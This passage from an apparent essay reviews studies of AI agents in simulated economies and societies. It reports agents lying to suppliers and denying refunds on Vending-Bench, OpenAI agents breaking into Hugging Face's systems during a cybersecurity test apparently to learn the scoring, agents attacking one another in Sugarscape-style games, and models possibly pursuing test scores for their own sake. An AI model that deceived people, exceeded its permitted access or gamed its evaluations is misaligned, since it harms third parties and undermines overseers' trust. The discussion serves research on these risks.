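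Agents can apparently win without cheating. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's claim that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the competitive version with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman was praising his own company's product, though he cited Andon Labs' results. If he is right, the instruction to maximise profit does not by itself produce fraud, and how each company trains its models matters a great deal.

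In one case outside a simulation, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a six-day inquiry that three researchers carried out at OpenAI. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the researchers judged that the agents' main motive was to understand how the test was scored.

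If METR is right, the agents broke in to complete a task that people had given them, not to benefit themselves. The unpaid refund also served an assigned task. The argument about theft applies to such goals too, and whether the intruders would benefit made no difference to Hugging Face.

### Whether agents with nothing at stake can be predators

*Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) argues that language-model agents are "predictors, not parties". A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and it loses nothing by predicting a quarrel. Cooperation is a problem only for those who could gain by acting against the group. On this view, a model can describe a theft perfectly without ever having had a reason to steal or to hold back, so a society of such agents cannot show what parties with something at stake would do.

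They add that text rarely shows what people would have gained by acting differently. A chess record shows who won, but a story about a man who kept his promise usually leaves out what he would have gained by breaking it. A model that has read many such stories may learn that people keep promises without learning when they would benefit from breaking them.

To test part of this, they ran 540 agents on three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro). The agents played in groups of four and drew materials from a shared store for eight periods. Some agents' instructions described payoffs that had no consequences. Others had a reserve of 50 that lost 20 each period, and the simulation removed any agent whose reserve reached zero. To survive, these agents had to draw an average of at least 13.75 a period, and they could draw up to 36.

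Between 22 and 32 per cent of the agents with reserves went bankrupt, depending on the model. The researchers also asked surviving agents how much they would take for each amount that others might take. None answered like a free rider, someone who takes the maximum whatever others do. About 30 per cent of people were free riders in a well-known experiment, but it used a different game.

Downes and colleagues admit a serious flaw in their design. The simulation granted every request in full, so no agent could hurt another by taking, and free riding was impossible. The flaw makes the bankruptcies more striking, because those agents could have saved themselves without hurting anyone. They seem to have followed a familiar story about sharing scarce supplies and overlooked the numbers that determined whether they survived.

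Having something at stake changed some agents' behaviour. When told that others were taking little, Llama's agents with reserves asked for about 12 units less than those without reserves, which brought their requests to just above what they needed to survive. Nova's agents changed similarly, but Claude's did not. The researchers caution that the agents may simply have been doing the new arithmetic in their instructions.

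The objection is strong against simulations meant to explain human societies. If Dai's agents had nothing to lose, we can learn little from their choice of a sovereign about why frightened people might choose one. The objection is much weaker against the argument about goal-directed AI, which requires only an agent that picks the best means to its goal. Downes and colleagues accept that a model that no longer learns can, in principle, still pursue an objective. They also expect better reasoning to move models towards whatever their instructions reward. A capable model told to maximise a bank balance should then cheat more where cheating raises the balance. Several Claude models behaved this way on Vending-Bench, but GPT-5.5 did not, if Altman is right.

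The objection is also open to doubt because developers train models by rewarding successful behaviour, and a model rewarded for passing tests might come to pursue passing for its own sake. Downes and colleagues reply that such a reward adjusts the model during training and is not a payoff inside the situation it later faces. That is true, but a habit of pursuing high scores could survive the training. They propose training agents in games where interests conflict and choices have lasting consequences, then seeing whether free riders appear. If they are right, this training would produce better models of human society and might also make agents more inclined to steal.

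### Stories, wording and small samples

The attacks in the Sugarscape-style study could be imitation. A scene with two starving characters, no food and a permitted act called "attack and kill" resembles many stories in which one character kills the other. Masumori and Ikegami found similar behaviour in preliminary tests with "attack and eliminate" and just "attack", but these phrases fit the same stories. Duffy and Kim used neutral labels in their experiment with human players, which avoided this problem. If models attacked as often under such labels, imitation would be a less likely explanation.

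An imitator can do as much damage as a maximiser, but in different situations. A maximiser takes when it gains by taking, while an imitator takes when its situation resembles a story about taking. If the situation resembles a story about sharing, the imitator may go bankrupt rather than take. Higher penalties should deter the maximiser, but they may affect the imitator only if they change which story its situation seems to resemble.

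In Rehm's study, wording greatly changed how often GPT-4o attacked and how agents voted on expulsion. The instruction to "do whatever it takes" may also have encouraged the fraud on Vending-Bench. A fair test would compare it with an instruction to make money honestly, to show how easily a business owner can prevent such fraud. The result would not excuse the fraud, since a real owner might also write a careless instruction.

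Some of the numbers are also very uncertain. Masumori and Ikegami do not say how many trials they ran, but their percentages and averages are consistent with six for each model and condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials by default and in one of six in the "game", and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8 per cent of the time. A model that attacks in 40 per cent of trials would have about a 5 per cent chance of never attacking in six, so a result of zero attacks does not prove that a model is peaceful.

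Borah's five runs per model may provide even less evidence than five independent runs would, because he set the models to choose their most likely answer every time. All five of Llama's runs with a king ended after two rounds with the same total payoff. The general pattern across eleven models is more convincing than the result for any one of them.

Rehm's votes are far more numerous, and the effect of hiding the victim appeared in seven of eight models, but all the votes concerned versions of one law about one lake. The Vending-Bench results come from longer and more realistic tasks, and several Claude models were dishonest, so this is unlikely to be an accident of one run. However, those models share a developer and probably much of their training, so they are not independent evidence about AI systems in general.
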